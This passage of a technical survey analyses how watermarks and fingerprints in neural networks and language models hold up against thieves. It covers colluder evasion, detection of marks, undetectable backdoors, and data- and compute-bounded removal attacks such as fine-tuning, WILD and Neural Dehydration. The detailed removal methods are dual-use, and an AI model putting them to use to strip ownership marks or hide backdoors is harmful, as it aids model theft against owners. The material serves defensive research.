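Colluders who don't know the secret queries and responses can still try to evade detection without changing the weights. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) considers colluders who run a service that sends every query to several copies of the model. The copies mostly agree on ordinary questions, so a disagreement suggests a fingerprint, and the service can withhold that answer. The owner can counter this by putting some fingerprints in more than one copy. If all the colluders' copies share a fingerprint, they give the same response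 to its query, and the colluders see no disagreement. The paper proves that with enough fingerprints the owner can identify at least one colluder, provided that the service gives the common answer whenever its copies agree. It reports that this requires an average of 500 or more fingerprints per model.

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) uses the same idea with a simpler count. Every pair of copies shares at least two fingerprints, so N copies need at least N(N − 1) fingerprints, or 9,900 for a hundred customers. This count covers only coalitions of two. Three colluders who refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree would hide any fingerprint that only two of them carry, so defending against larger coalitions requires fingerprints shared by more copies.

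Tracing may also make a watermark somewhat less robust against a thief with only one copy. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), the mode that gives every user the same mark is more robust than the mode that distinguishes between users.

Liu and colleagues mark language models that send each word to a few of many specialised subnetworks. Each customer's mark is a string of symbols, which the owner writes into the model by adding one ready-made set of weight changes per symbol. The strings come from a Tardos code, a randomised code designed so that at least one source can still be identified from a mixture of several strings. Liu and colleagues report that the scheme withstands a thief who averages several customers' copies, but they claim this only up to a number of copies that depends on the capacity of the code and the number of customers.

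## Whether the thief knows that the model is marked

A thief looks for a key or compares copies only after suspecting a watermark. An employee who takes a model file to a new job may never think of one, and then even a weak mark stays in place and the owner's check succeeds. The thief's suspicion is the probability p that they assign to the model being marked. For an unsuspecting thief, p is effectively zero. A thief who has heard that companies mark their models, but knows nothing about this one, might put p at 10 percent. A thief can also test the model for traces of a mark and raise or lower p based on the result.

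Threat models differ in whether they assume the thief knows that the model is marked. *Seeds Don't Lie* (Shams, Nassi and colleagues, 2022) tests both a "naive" thief, who suspects nothing, and an "informed" one, who knows about the mark but not the secret inputs. Both copy the model by extraction, and the informed thief also tries to weaken the mark, for instance by pruning the copy. In both cases, the owner's check separated copies from independently trained models with an AUC above 0.9. (AUC is the chance that a random copy scores higher than a random independent model.) Knowing about the mark therefore helped the informed thief little, at least with general-purpose attacks.

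The owner in that study collects images that the model and its copies misclassify but other networks get right. Such images exist because two networks trained on the same data make somewhat different mistakes if their training starts from different random numbers, and an extracted copy inherits some of the original's mistakes. A thief who inspects the model can't find a mark, because the owner never altered the model.

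The thief in *TATTOOED* is "aware of the possibility" of a mark, and so considers one possible but not certain. Lee and colleagues assume the thief is certain that the model is marked, even when the thief doesn't know the watermarking scheme, so they have no result for a thief who doesn't suspect a mark.

### Undetectability as a requirement

Boenisch lists secrecy among the requirements for a watermark, and ranks detection as the weakest attack because it leaves the mark in place, though it can help prepare other attacks. Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *RIGA*, define the requirement as a game. The owner trains one model with a mark and one without, then flips a coin to choose which to give the adversary. The mark is covert if no polynomial-time adversary can identify which model it received with a success rate much above one half. They want this property because it may deter a thief from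 attempting removal, but they call it "not strictly necessary".

A covert mark prevents the thief from learning whether the model is marked by inspecting it, so p, the thief's estimate of the probability that it is marked, doesn't change. A thief who started with an estimate of 10 percent has no reason to lower it after finding no mark.

### Traces in the weights

In 2017, Uchida and colleagues considered whether a thief could detect a mark from a model's weights. They compared the distribution of a layer's weights with and without the mark for three kinds of key. Two kinds changed the distribution visibly. The third, a table of random numbers, did not change it significantly, and they used it from then on.

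That comparison was too lenient. Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the scheme changes the distribution enough to reveal that a mark exists and how long it is. They then used the length to remove the mark by overwriting it with another. The likely cause is the loss term that writes the bits. It keeps falling as the owner's secret sums move away from zero but never reaches its minimum, so training keeps enlarging the weights involved, and a longer message strengthens this effect.

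The owner's training method can also reveal the mark. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González (2020), in *Adam and the Ants*, found that when a model is marked with Uchida and colleagues' scheme using Adam, a popular method for updating weights, the weights move in unison and pile up in conspicuous spikes, which does not happen with plain stochastic gradient descent. They propose a modified scheme that works with Adam, but an owner who used Adam with the original 2017 scheme could have made the mark obvious without noticing.

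### A detector for trigger sets

A trigger set affects the weights less directly, but it can leave traces too. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, built a detector for marks made of abstract images, as in the running example. Their thief holds the weights, knows the embedding method and has data for a similar task. The thief trains ten marked and ten unmarked models, runs 10,000 images through each, and records the activity of the last convolutional layer. The thief then trains another network on these records to detect whether a model is marked.

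Shafieinejad and colleagues trained the detector on one image collection and tested it on models for another, using CIFAR-10 and ten groups of classes from CIFAR-100. The detector was right 74 percent of the time on average, and between 60 and 87 percent in individual tests, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is useful evidence but far from proof, and they tried only one kind of trigger set.

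The different collections make the test realistic, because a thief who could train ten accurate unmarked models for the owner's own task would use one of those. Even so, building the detector takes much longer than removing the mark. In the same study, training one marked CIFAR-10 model took 112 minutes, so twenty would take about 37 hours, while a thief with the weights could remove the mark in 33 minutes. The thief can reuse the detector on other models and use it to check whether a removal worked.

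This thief knows the watermarking scheme but not whether the model is marked, whereas Lee and colleagues assume a thief who knows the model is marked but not with which scheme. A thief who knew neither would need a separate detector for every plausible scheme.

### Schemes that hide their traces

In RIGA, the owner trains the marked model against a detector that learns to tell its weights from those of unmarked models, and the loss penalizes the marked model whenever the detector succeeds. Wang and Kerschbaum tested this with fresh detectors, each trained on 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked models of the same design and tested on 100 of each. They assumed the thief knew the training data and which layer held the mark. For all three schemes tested, including that of Uchida and colleagues, detectors were right more than 90 percent of the time when the marked models were trained without this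 penalty, but rarely more than 60 percent when it was added.

This is strong evidence, because the thief in the test had far more help than a real one would have. But 60 percent accuracy on 200 models is almost three standard deviations above guessing, so a small trace of the mark may remain. The method also requires the owner to have many unmarked models to imitate. Wang and Kerschbaum trained 500 for each task, which is feasible for recognising handwritten digits but not for a large language model.

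*Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) hides the mark from a detector by calculating which distribution of marked weights is closest to that of unmarked weights. The owner still has to choose the mark's strength, and a mark that is too strong is easy to detect.

The evidence for *TATTOOED* is much weaker. The owner adds a faint random-looking pattern to the weights for each bit of the message, and *TATTOOED* argues that nobody without the key can tell these patterns from noise. Its test compares the weights of one small digit classifier with and without the mark, and the two distributions look nearly identical. Uchida and colleagues relied on the same kind of comparison, and a better test overturned their conclusion. Adding noise must widen the distribution at least slightly, and only a trained detector could show whether that change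 can be told apart from the ordinary variation between networks.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest contractor who trains a classifier for a client can hide an undetectable backdoor in it, meaning a secret way to change its answers. A trigger set is also a backdoor, so the results are relevant to watermarks.

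If the client can only send queries, the contractor can use digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The contractor adds a component that reads part of each input as a signature on the rest, and changes the answer only if the signature is valid. Without the key, no feasible computation can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. But the contractor does not disguise the signature checker, so a thief with the weights might recognise it and remove it.

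The proofs that apply to someone who holds the weights cover only two simple kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random numbers. The contractor follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with those numbers. For one kind, detecting the backdoor would require solving lattice problems that underlie much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. For the other, it would require finding a sparse pattern in noisy data, which researchers also believe to be infeasible. The proofs don't extend to ordinary deep networks, in which training changes every layer. An undetectable mark is also not necessarily hard to remove, and Goldwasser and colleagues, who describe their work as a proof of concept, leave open whether these backdoors can survive further training.

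Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume it may contain a backdoor. A thief is in much the same position as that user.

### Should a thief treat every model as marked?

A thief who can never rule out a mark may have reason to treat every model as marked, depending on how much the thief must give up to remove a mark. If the thief does treat every model as marked, the owner gains nothing by hiding the mark's existence.

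Suppose a thief has the classifier from the running example. Trying to remove the mark works 90 percent of the time and lowers the classifier's accuracy by three points, about as much as Shafieinejad and colleagues lost on CIFAR-10 with this kind of mark. Each lost point costs the thief $20,000 in sales. If the owner finds the mark, the thief loses $500,000, and the owner always finds a mark that the thief has left alone. The dollar amounts and the success rate are invented.

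Leaving the model alone costs the thief p × $500,000 on average. Attempting removal costs $60,000 for certain, plus p × $50,000 on average for the cases where it fails.

| Thief's belief that the model is marked (p) | Average cost of leaving it alone | Average cost of attempting removal | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $60,000 | leave it |
| 4% | $20,000 | $62,000 | leave it |
| 10% | $50,000 | $65,000 | leave it |
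| 24% | $120,000 | $72,000 | remove |
| 30% | $150,000 | $75,000 | remove |
| 100% | $500,000 | $110,000 | remove |

Attempting removal is worth the cost if p is greater than C/(sL), where C is the cost of the attempt, s its chance of success and L the loss if the owner finds the mark. Here the break-even point is about 13 percent. A thief who initially sees a 30 percent chance that the model is marked attempts removal with or without confirmation, so hiding the mark's existence gains the owner nothing. A thief who starts at 10 percent does not attempt removal without confirmation and, if the model is marked, loses $500,000 instead of the average of $110,000 with an attempt.

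A detector could change this thief's mind. Suppose it is right 74 percent of the time on both marked and unmarked models. A positive result raises p from 10 to 24 percent, and a negative one lowers it to 4 percent. Acting on the result reduces the thief's average cost from $50,000 to about $35,000, a saving that probably more than covers 37 hours of computing. Without the detector, none of the marked copies escape, but with it about two thirds do, so an undetectable mark is most valuable in this case.

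The break-even point falls as removal gets easier or the penalty rises. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that inserts dummy neurons to disrupt marks stored in the weights. The attack requires no knowledge of the mark and very little computation, provably leaves the model's performance unchanged, and makes more than half of the extracted bits wrong. C is close to zero for this attack, so any suspicion justifies it. The argument that hiding gains nothing is therefore correct for such marks, except against a thief who suspects nothing.

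### Keeping quiet or announcing the mark

An owner could instead announce that all of their models carry marks. This raises p to one, which increases the cost of the thief's cheapest option in the example from $50,000 to $110,000. Someone who expects to make $80,000 from the model would steal it if p were 10 percent, but not after the announcement.

Someone who expects to make $200,000 steals the model whether or not the owner announces the mark. Without the announcement, this thief leaves the mark in place and the owner finds it. After the announcement, the thief tries to remove it and escapes nine times out of ten. So the announcement prevents the less profitable thefts but makes the more profitable ones harder to prove.

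If the mark were so hard to remove that an attempt worked only one time in ten, trying would cost the thief $510,000 on average, more than leaving the mark alone. The announcement would then deter anyone who expected to make less than $500,000. An owner therefore has good reason to announce a robust mark but may do better to keep a fragile one secret.

If an owner announces the mark, the threat model needs to assume a thief who is certain that it exists. The thief must be at least Lee and colleagues' scheme-blind thief, or a scheme-aware one if the announcement names the scheme. The owner doesn't need the mark to be undetectable and may even prefer a detectable one, because owners can falsely claim that a model is marked, and a thief has more reason to believe the claim if a test confirms it.

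An owner who keeps the mark secret can use a weaker threat model, in which p is below the break-even point. But the mark then has to escape detection by trained detectors, and nobody may reveal that it exists. A public commitment to the key reveals the mark if it names the model, though a private timestamp does not. After the first lawsuit, anyone who steals one of the owner's models will expect it to be marked.

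## How much data the thief holds

A thief needs data to attack the watermark. Most removal methods disturb the stolen weights and then use examples of the task to repair the damage, while model extraction needs inputs to send to the marked model. Threat models usually state this resource as a fraction of the training data, such as "20 percent", but two thieves with the same fraction can have very different chances of success.

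### What a fraction leaves out

A useful assumption about the thief's data has to give the number of examples, the distribution they come from, whether they have true labels, and whether the owner also trained on them. The classifier in the running example was trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so 20 percent of its training data is 10,000 images. One thief might hold 10,000 of those same images with their labels, because they leaked along with the model. Another might have taken 10,000 new photographs of cats, trucks and the other eight classes and labelled none of them. A third might have 10,000 labelled photographs of furniture, few of which would help train the copy to recognise cats.

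The thief doesn't always need true labels, because the stolen model can label the thief's images. But training a model further on its own labels hardly changes it, since it already predicts them. In *SoK*, Lukas and colleagues therefore used true labels for plain fine-tuning and predicted labels for the variants that first reset the last layer.

Overlap with the owner's data both helps and hurts the thief. A network usually fits its own training images almost perfectly, so if the thief uses the marked model to label those images, nearly every label will be correct. On new photographs, a classifier that is 94 percent accurate mislabels 6 percent. But the copy can learn something from new photographs that the owner's model never learned, which helps make up for accuracy lost during watermark removal.

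### Published assumptions in common units

Much of the work on reducing how much data the thief needs concerns three attacks on trigger-set marks, all of which require the stolen weights. *REFIT* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) fine-tunes the stolen model so that it forgets its triggers. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents WILD, a method meant to work with fewer images. *Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs approximations of the triggers from the model itself and needs very few images or none. The table converts the data assumptions of these attacks, and of two studies from earlier sections, into numbers of CIFAR-10 images.

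| Study | Data as stated | Number of images | True labels? | Did the owner train on them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK*, attacks on the stolen weights | a third of the training set | 50,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 16,700 | for some attacks | no |
| *SoK*, extraction | the whole training set | 50,000 | no | yes |
| Lee and colleagues | half the test set | 10,000 ÷ 2 = 5,000 | yes | no |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 to 80% of the training set | 10,000 to 40,000 | yes | yes |
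| Liu and colleagues | 10, 20 or 40% of the training set | 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 | yes | yes |
| Lu and colleagues | 2% of the training set's size | 1,000 | yes | not necessarily |
| Lu and colleagues | images from another distribution | 2,000 | no | no |
| Lu and colleagues | nothing | 0 | – | – |

Papers also differ in what the thief's fraction is a fraction of. When the thief in *SoK* holds a third of the training set, the owner trains on the other two thirds, so the thief has half as many images as the owner. Poursiami and colleagues give the thief a fifth of the official training set and the owner 72 percent. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images, the thief gets 12,000 images and the owner 43,200, so the thief has 28 percent as many as the owner. In *REFIT*, "20 percent" means a fifth of the owner's own training data, so the owner has trained on every image the thief holds.

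*SoK* recommends that anyone who reports a removal attack list how much data and how many true labels the attack used. The list should also include overlap.

### Extraction with unlabelled images

Extraction needs more images than an attack on the stolen weights, because the new network usually has to learn the task from scratch. Lukas and colleagues therefore gave their extraction attacks the entire training set without labels, then measured how much of it the attacks needed. The watermarked models were 94.20 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 and 75.48 percent on ImageNet. A copy could be up to five points less accurate, so it had to reach about 89 percent on CIFAR-10 and 70 percent on ImageNet.

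On CIFAR-10, a thief who trained a network from fresh weights needed about 20,000 images, while one who used transfer learning, starting from a public network, needed about 5,000. On ImageNet, both approaches needed at least 500,000 of the 1.28 million images, and the public network gave no advantage in accuracy once the thief had more than 250,000.

As fractions, these requirements are 40 percent and 10 percent of CIFAR-10, and 39 percent of ImageNet. A threat model that allowed all thieves 10 percent of the dataset would give them enough for the transfer-learning attack on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, 10 percent is 128,000 images, only about a quarter of what the attack needs. The attack's requirements match better when measured in images per class, since 5,000 images of ten classes and 500,000 images of a thousand classes both come to 500 per class, though two datasets are too few to establish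 a rule.

The thief in these experiments had no true labels, but the marked model's labels were probably close to them, because the owner had trained the model on the same images. A thief with new photographs would get wrong labels for about 6 percent of them on CIFAR-10 and a quarter of them on ImageNet, and might need more images as a result. These errors would hinder the thief less than their rates suggest, because the thief in *SoK* sees a confidence score for every class, and the correct class often scores well even when the model's top answer is wrong.

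Images from the wrong distribution were a poor replacement. Lukas and colleagues also tried extraction with 1.7 million pictures from Open Images, a general collection of photographs, 34 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. On ImageNet, the resulting copies were not accurate enough. On CIFAR-10, the three marks stored inside the network disappeared, but all seven trigger-set marks tested survived. They may have survived because such a varied collection includes pictures that resemble the triggers, so the thief copies the marked behaviour too.

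The amount of data a thief needs depends on more than the type of attack. Lu and colleagues repeated the combination of transfer learning and label smoothing that had removed all 11 marks in *SoK*. Their copies were only about 79 percent accurate with 16,700 CIFAR-10 images, although Lukas and colleagues had found 5,000 enough for transfer learning. The public network or the training settings may explain the difference. Anyone who uses a data cap to exclude extraction from a threat model should therefore measure how much data the attack needs with the best public network available.

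### Making the stolen model forget

A thief who has the weights starts with a model that already performs the task, so the thief needs images only to repair the damage caused by removing the watermark. Adi and colleagues found that their watermark survived fine-tuning even when the thief had as much data as the owner. Chen and colleagues traced this to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Adi and colleagues had fine-tuned at a rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the starting rate in the original training.

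In a later test, a thief with a fifth of the training set retrained a model marked in the same way, doubling the learning rate every 20 passes over the data. The model barely changed at a rate of about 0.001 and began to change noticeably at about 0.005. At higher rates, trigger-set recall fell to a low level. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped each time the rate doubled, but it recovered because those images were still in the training data. Trigger-set recall did not recover because the thief's data contained no triggers. In the earlier test, the thief had plenty of data but used an attack that could not exploit it.

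The cleaned models recovered more accuracy when the thief had more data. With 80 percent of the training set, they were more accurate than the marked models for every scheme in the study. With 20 percent, they typically lost about two percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and up to five on CIFAR-100. The two datasets have the same number of training images, but CIFAR-100 divides them among 100 classes instead of 10, so a thief with 20 percent of the data had only 100 images per class, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

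Chen and colleagues reduced this loss in two ways. One is a penalty for changing weights that matter to the ordinary task:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i in the stolen model, θᵢ is its new value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures how strongly the model's answers depend on that weight. The thief estimates Fᵢ from their own images, which include no triggers, so a weight that mainly affects the answers to triggers gets a low Fᵢ and can change freely. The penalty typically recovered almost one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and up to three on CIFAR-100, though less for one of the four kinds of watermark.

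The other is to add unlabelled pictures from elsewhere and let the stolen model label them. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 pictures from a collection called STL-10, or more than a million shrunken ImageNet pictures. Many show things outside the model's classes, so their labels can be meaningless, but training on them still teaches the copy to respond as the original does. This substantially reduced the number of labelled task images the thief needed. Pictures from elsewhere failed in *SoK* when the thief had nothing else, but they are useful alongside a small set of task images.

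The thief may also want the model for a different task. In another experiment, the thief had the 5,000 labelled images of STL-10, too few to train an accurate classifier, and adapted a stolen CIFAR-10 model to them. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate removed the mark without reducing accuracy on the new task. The thief had none of the owner's training data and needed none, because it was not trying to match the owner's model on CIFAR-10. Capping the fraction of the owner's data that a thief holds therefore does not limit this kind of thief.

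### Fewer images, less accuracy

WILD starts from the observation that many triggers are ordinary photographs that are partly covered. The thief makes ten versions of each image, fills a random rectangle in each with noise, and trains the model to classify them correctly. A second loss term pulls the model's internal response to a damaged image towards its response to the intact one. The thief doesn't need to know what the real trigger pattern looks like.

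Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three amounts of data. The table gives results for one version of the method against a mark made of 100 unrelated pictures, all labeled "airplane".

| Thief's images | Accuracy | Trigger-set recall |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.69% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 87.12% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 89.06% | 14% |
| 20,000 | 89.55% | 17% |

Four times as many images raised accuracy by 2.4 points but left recall about the same. As in *REFIT*, the extra data mainly preserved the model's usefulness. Recall is also so close to the limit that the verdict is fragile. Against the 14.85 percent threshold from *SoK*, only the copy made with 10,000 images would escape. (A second version of WILD left 18, 16 and 12 percent.)

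WILD was less reliable with 5,000 images. One version almost erased a noise mark, leaving recall at 1.17 percent with a loss of 1.5 points of accuracy. Against a small square in the corner, the same version left recall at 97.42 percent, compared with 6.64 percent when the thief had 10,000 images. Another version cut recall to 2.78 percent with 5,000 images, but lost just over five points of accuracy. So 5,000 images may be near the lower limit for this approach. *Detect and remove watermark in deep neural networks via generative adversarial networks* (2021) still calls WILD's data requirement very large for an attacker, and proposes a method that needs less.

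### A thousand images, or none

Neural Dehydration gets much of its data from the stolen model. A marked model has to memorise its triggers, so its weights contain information about them. For each class, the attack starts with random noise and adjusts it until the model confidently assigns it to that class. The resulting images don't look like real photographs, but they share features with the triggers, such as the white patches used in one scheme. Fine-tuning then trains the model to stop giving the marked answer for these images.

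Two refinements protect accuracy. If every trigger has the same label, the model's answers for that class are unusually stable under small disturbances, so the thief can find the class and attack it alone. The thief also sorts the reconstructed images by whether they look more like ordinary members of the class or more like triggers. When all the triggers share a label, the ordinary-looking images can replace real training images, so the thief can attack without any data.

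Lu and colleagues count a mark as removed if the match falls below a threshold and the copy keeps at least 90 percent of its accuracy. For a model that starts at 93.9 percent, that allows a loss of 9.4 points, almost twice the five points that *SoK* allows. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under their own rule and how many of the removals also meet the stricter *SoK* limit.

| Thief's data | Schemes tested | Marks removed | Removed within five points | Accuracy of the cleaned copies |
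|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 10 | 8 | 86.0 to 93.3% |
| 2,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 images | 10 | 9 | 6 | 83.5 to 92.7% |
| None | 5 | 5 | 4 | 88.6 to 90.7% |

(In the second row, one of the nine copies kept 89.9 percent of its accuracy, going by the rounded figures, which is just short of the rule.)

These are strong results for so little data. With the same 1,000 images, extraction produced copies that were less than 50 percent accurate, so the thief needed the stolen weights to do well. However, the "other distribution", CIFAR-100, differs only mildly from CIFAR-10, since both consist of the same kind of tiny photographs. A thief who had only X-rays would probably do worse.

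The random-label mark of the running example was the hardest to remove. With 1,000 images, removing it lowered accuracy by 7.9 points and brought the match only just below the threshold. With the CIFAR-100 images, the attack failed. Lu and colleagues think that foreign images activate some of the same neurons as the abstract triggers, so training on them helps preserve the mark. They did not test any scheme with separate labels in the setting without data, because the ordinary-looking reconstructions for those schemes may still contain part of the mark.

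An owner can also mislead the attack with decoy triggers. Lu and colleagues added 200 extra triggers, all with the same label, to a model that already had the random-label watermark. The attack then misidentified that label as the only one the watermark used, targeted it alone, and left the real watermark almost intact. The extra triggers lowered accuracy by about three points on average. A thief who expected decoys could treat every class as suspect, but this would lower accuracy somewhat further.

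### When knowledge replaces data

Neural Dehydration doesn't require the thief to know the watermarking scheme. A thief who knows where the mark is can attack it without data in a simpler way. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González showed this for marks in the scaling factors of batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network.

The attack works without data because each of these layers stores the average and spread of the signals it received during training. The thief generates artificial signals with the same statistics, passes them through the layer, and measures the overall average and spread of the output. The thief then uses those two numbers to replace all the layer's individual scaling factors and offsets. This wipes out the message and keeps the signals roughly in the range that the next layer normally receives.

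The thief then has to repair the model. Starting from noise, they produce 1,600 artificial images that the stolen model assigns to randomly chosen classes and that match the stored statistics. The images are poor, and Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González doubt that anyone could train a new model on them. They are good enough for this repair because the thief adjusts only the scaling factors and offsets. The attack still assumes that the thief knows how to normalise the model's inputs, which requires the average and spread of the original training images.

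The thief in this setting may be one of 20 parties who trained the model together, and so may have some real images of the task, about 2,500 if the parties shared CIFAR-10 equally. Repairing the model with real images instead of artificial ones improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.8 points in three of four comparisons, but it also restored some of the mark in all four. The effect on the mark was largest for the AlexNet network, where 59.1 percent of the bits matched after repair with real images, compared with 52.4 percent with artificial ones. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González suggest that real images guide the model back towards its original state.

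Something similar may have happened with Neural Dehydration. Against a mark made of slightly altered photographs, a thief with 1,000 images reduced the match to 44.3, below the threshold of 50, while a thief with 16,700 images reduced it only to 50.6. The larger set also raised the model's accuracy from 88.1 to 92.8 percent. The thief could have left the extra images unused, so a test that always uses everything the thief holds can make the mark look stronger than it is.

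A party's own data may also be skewed. When each of the 20 parties had an unrepresentative share of the images, repair with local data gave unpredictable results, while repair with the artificial images still worked adequately. A hospital that sees mostly one disease, for example, has real, labelled data for the task, but training on it could make the model much less accurate on other diseases.

### A mark that resists reconstruction

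Attacks that reconstruct triggers succeed because an approximate trigger is good enough. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *SEW*. Their trigger is a patch of 6 by 6 random pixels that the owner adds to a photograph, and the model learns to put such photographs in a chosen class. The owner also trains the model on an equal number of photographs that carry a noisy version of the patch but keep their correct labels, so the model learns to ignore approximate triggers.

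Qiu and colleagues measure the effect of training on near misses by adding noise to the trigger until the watermark stops responding. On CIFAR-10, this training lowered the noise the watermark could tolerate from a standard deviation of 0.357 to 0.036, so a thief searching for the trigger has to match it much more closely.

Neural Dehydration reduced recall to 2.67 percent without this training, but only to 98.67 percent with it. With the training, two other reconstruction attacks left recall above 97 percent. Fine-tuning and pruning weakened the mark only when they also badly damaged accuracy. A thief who knows the scheme could blur the trigger by adding noise to every input, but enough noise to cut recall to 15 percent also cut accuracy from 93.0 to 62.6 percent.

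The result against Neural Dehydration is impressive, but the thief in that test lost only 0.6 points of accuracy out of an allowed five, so a harsher attack was possible. The same experiments suggest that this could matter. Neural Dehydration left recall at 88.67 percent for an older scheme that relabels ordinary photographs, with a loss of about one point of accuracy. Lu and colleagues report removing that scheme's mark from a different network with a loss of 4.7 points.

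Qiu and colleagues also summarise what each type of attack requires. Extraction needs the least access, but a lot of data and training. Pruning needs little data or training but reduces accuracy, while attacks that reconstruct and unlearn the triggers need little data and reduce accuracy only slightly. They rate fine-tuning above "low" for access, data, training and loss of accuracy. The summary is a fair guide to which attacks a given thief can carry out, but it treats data as a single quantity.

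Qiu and colleagues leave out extraction because they think a thief with enough data for it would more likely train their own model. This is the retraining argument, and it holds only if the data is labelled. A thief with 5,000 unlabelled photographs can't train a good CIFAR-10 classifier alone, but in *SoK* that was enough for extraction by transfer learning. SEW is meant to stop a thief who already has the weights, and who can therefore run this attack too. Clean queries don't contain the patch, so there is no obvious reason for the mark to transfer to the extracted model. SEW may well be robust against thieves with 1,000 images but fail against those with 5,000.

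### What a fraction should mean for a language model

All the experiments above concern image classifiers, which learn one task from one labelled dataset. A large language model usually learns in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, mostly from the web. Post-training then makes it a useful assistant, using much smaller sets of example conversations, human judgements of which answer is better, and problems with checked solutions. Anyone can collect web text, but the owner's post-training data is usually private and expensive to reproduce.

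The fraction of the training data that a thief holds is almost meaningless in this case. Suppose an owner pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens of web text and post-trains it on a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each (the numbers are invented). The conversations come to a billion tokens, so a thief who has stolen all of them holds only 0.01 percent of the training data. Someone who has downloaded one percent of the web text holds 100 times as much, but a competitor could download all of it too.

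The thief's most important data is what they need to repair the abilities that removing the watermark damages. Training a stolen assistant on web text at a high learning rate may remove its secret responses, but it may also damage its ability to follow instructions. More web text won't restore that ability, but a few thousand good conversations might. A threat model for a marked assistant should therefore assume that the thief has as much public text as they can process, and apply any limit to the post-training data. It should specify how many conversations, judgements and checked problems the thief has, on which subjects, and whether they come from the owner's set.

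The thief can write a million questions, let the stolen model answer them, and use the answers for the repair, much as predicted labels can replace true ones for an image classifier. A cap on the owner's conversations therefore restricts the thief about as little as a cap on true labels restricts extraction from such a classifier. The owner does have an advantage if the watermark makes certain word pairs more frequent, because the answers may contain the watermark and a copy trained on them could learn it again. Secret responses to rare queries are unlikely to appear in the answers.

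Some attacks need no training data, such as the query filters and word blocking that Nasery and colleagues tested. Attacks like Neural Dehydration may also work on language models. Lu and colleagues suggest that prompts, instead of reconstructed images, could extract the hidden information from a language model, but they leave this to future work.

A fraction would be a less informative measure of the thief's data than the quality of the best model the thief could build from it without the stolen model. Chen and colleagues include such a baseline for image classifiers by training a new network on the thief's images alone. For a language model, the equivalent is to post-train a public base model on the thief's conversations and compare it with the stolen assistant.

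## How much computing power and which other models the thief has

A thief needs enough computing power to train on the data they have. Threat models state the limit on this power as polynomial time, as a share of the owner's training time, or as a sum of money. They often leave out the models that other people have already trained, which can save the thief most of the computing and some of the data.

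### Polynomial time, training time and money

Adi and colleagues' removal game limits the thief to polynomial time, which excludes hardly any real thief. The limit comes from cryptography, where it works because the designer can make an attack require as much computation as necessary. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys to try, so a few dozen more bits can make a feasible search infeasible. Watermark designers have no such control, because, as *SoK* points out, no theory guarantees that removing a watermark ever becomes infeasible. If the owner in the running example doubles the trigger set from 100 images to 200, transfer learning takes the thief the same amount of computation as before, because the thief trains on ordinary photographs and never needs the triggers.

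A limit on the share of training time is more useful than an absolute limit because it stays meaningful as hardware gets faster and shows whether the theft saves any computing. Lukas and colleagues call an attack fast if it takes under 25 percent of the training time, medium if it takes up to 75 percent, and slow if it takes more. Yan and colleagues set a looser limit, requiring only that an attack use no more computing than training from scratch.

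The labels can mislead for small models. On a single Tesla P100 graphics card, Lukas and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier in about an hour and their ImageNet classifier in about 100 hours. Transfer learning took about 24 minutes on CIFAR-10, or 40 percent of the training time, and about 23 hours on ImageNet, or 23 percent. The 24-minute attack would therefore count as medium and the 23-hour attack as fast. Lukas and colleagues avoid this by rating every attack on its ImageNet time.

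The share also leaves out computation outside training. Lukas and colleagues give no running time for attacks such as blurring each input, because these require no training. But such an attack uses computing power on every query for as long as the service runs.

Staff costs are a larger omission. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a study by the research institute Epoch AI, puts hardware at 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing a leading model, research staff at 29 to 49 percent and energy at 2 to 6 percent. If a model cost $100 million, with $64 million spent on hardware and energy and $36 million on staff, an attack that takes 75 percent of the original computing would cost $48 million. Such an attack is at the edge of the "slow" category, but it can still be worthwhile because the thief saves $52 million, less the cost of the thief's own engineers.

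Money is the third measure. Lukas and colleagues rented their graphics card at $0.43 an hour, so training the ImageNet classifier cost $43 and removing a mark by transfer learning cost about $10. They conclude that the price is "almost insignificant" and probably doesn't deter anyone.

### When training costs millions

For an ImageNet classifier, that conclusion is clearly right. But if the thief could train the whole model for $43, stealing it saves only about $33 of computing. The thief must be after something else, most likely the labelled images used to train it. This supports *SoK*'s decision to limit the thief's labels instead of computing power.

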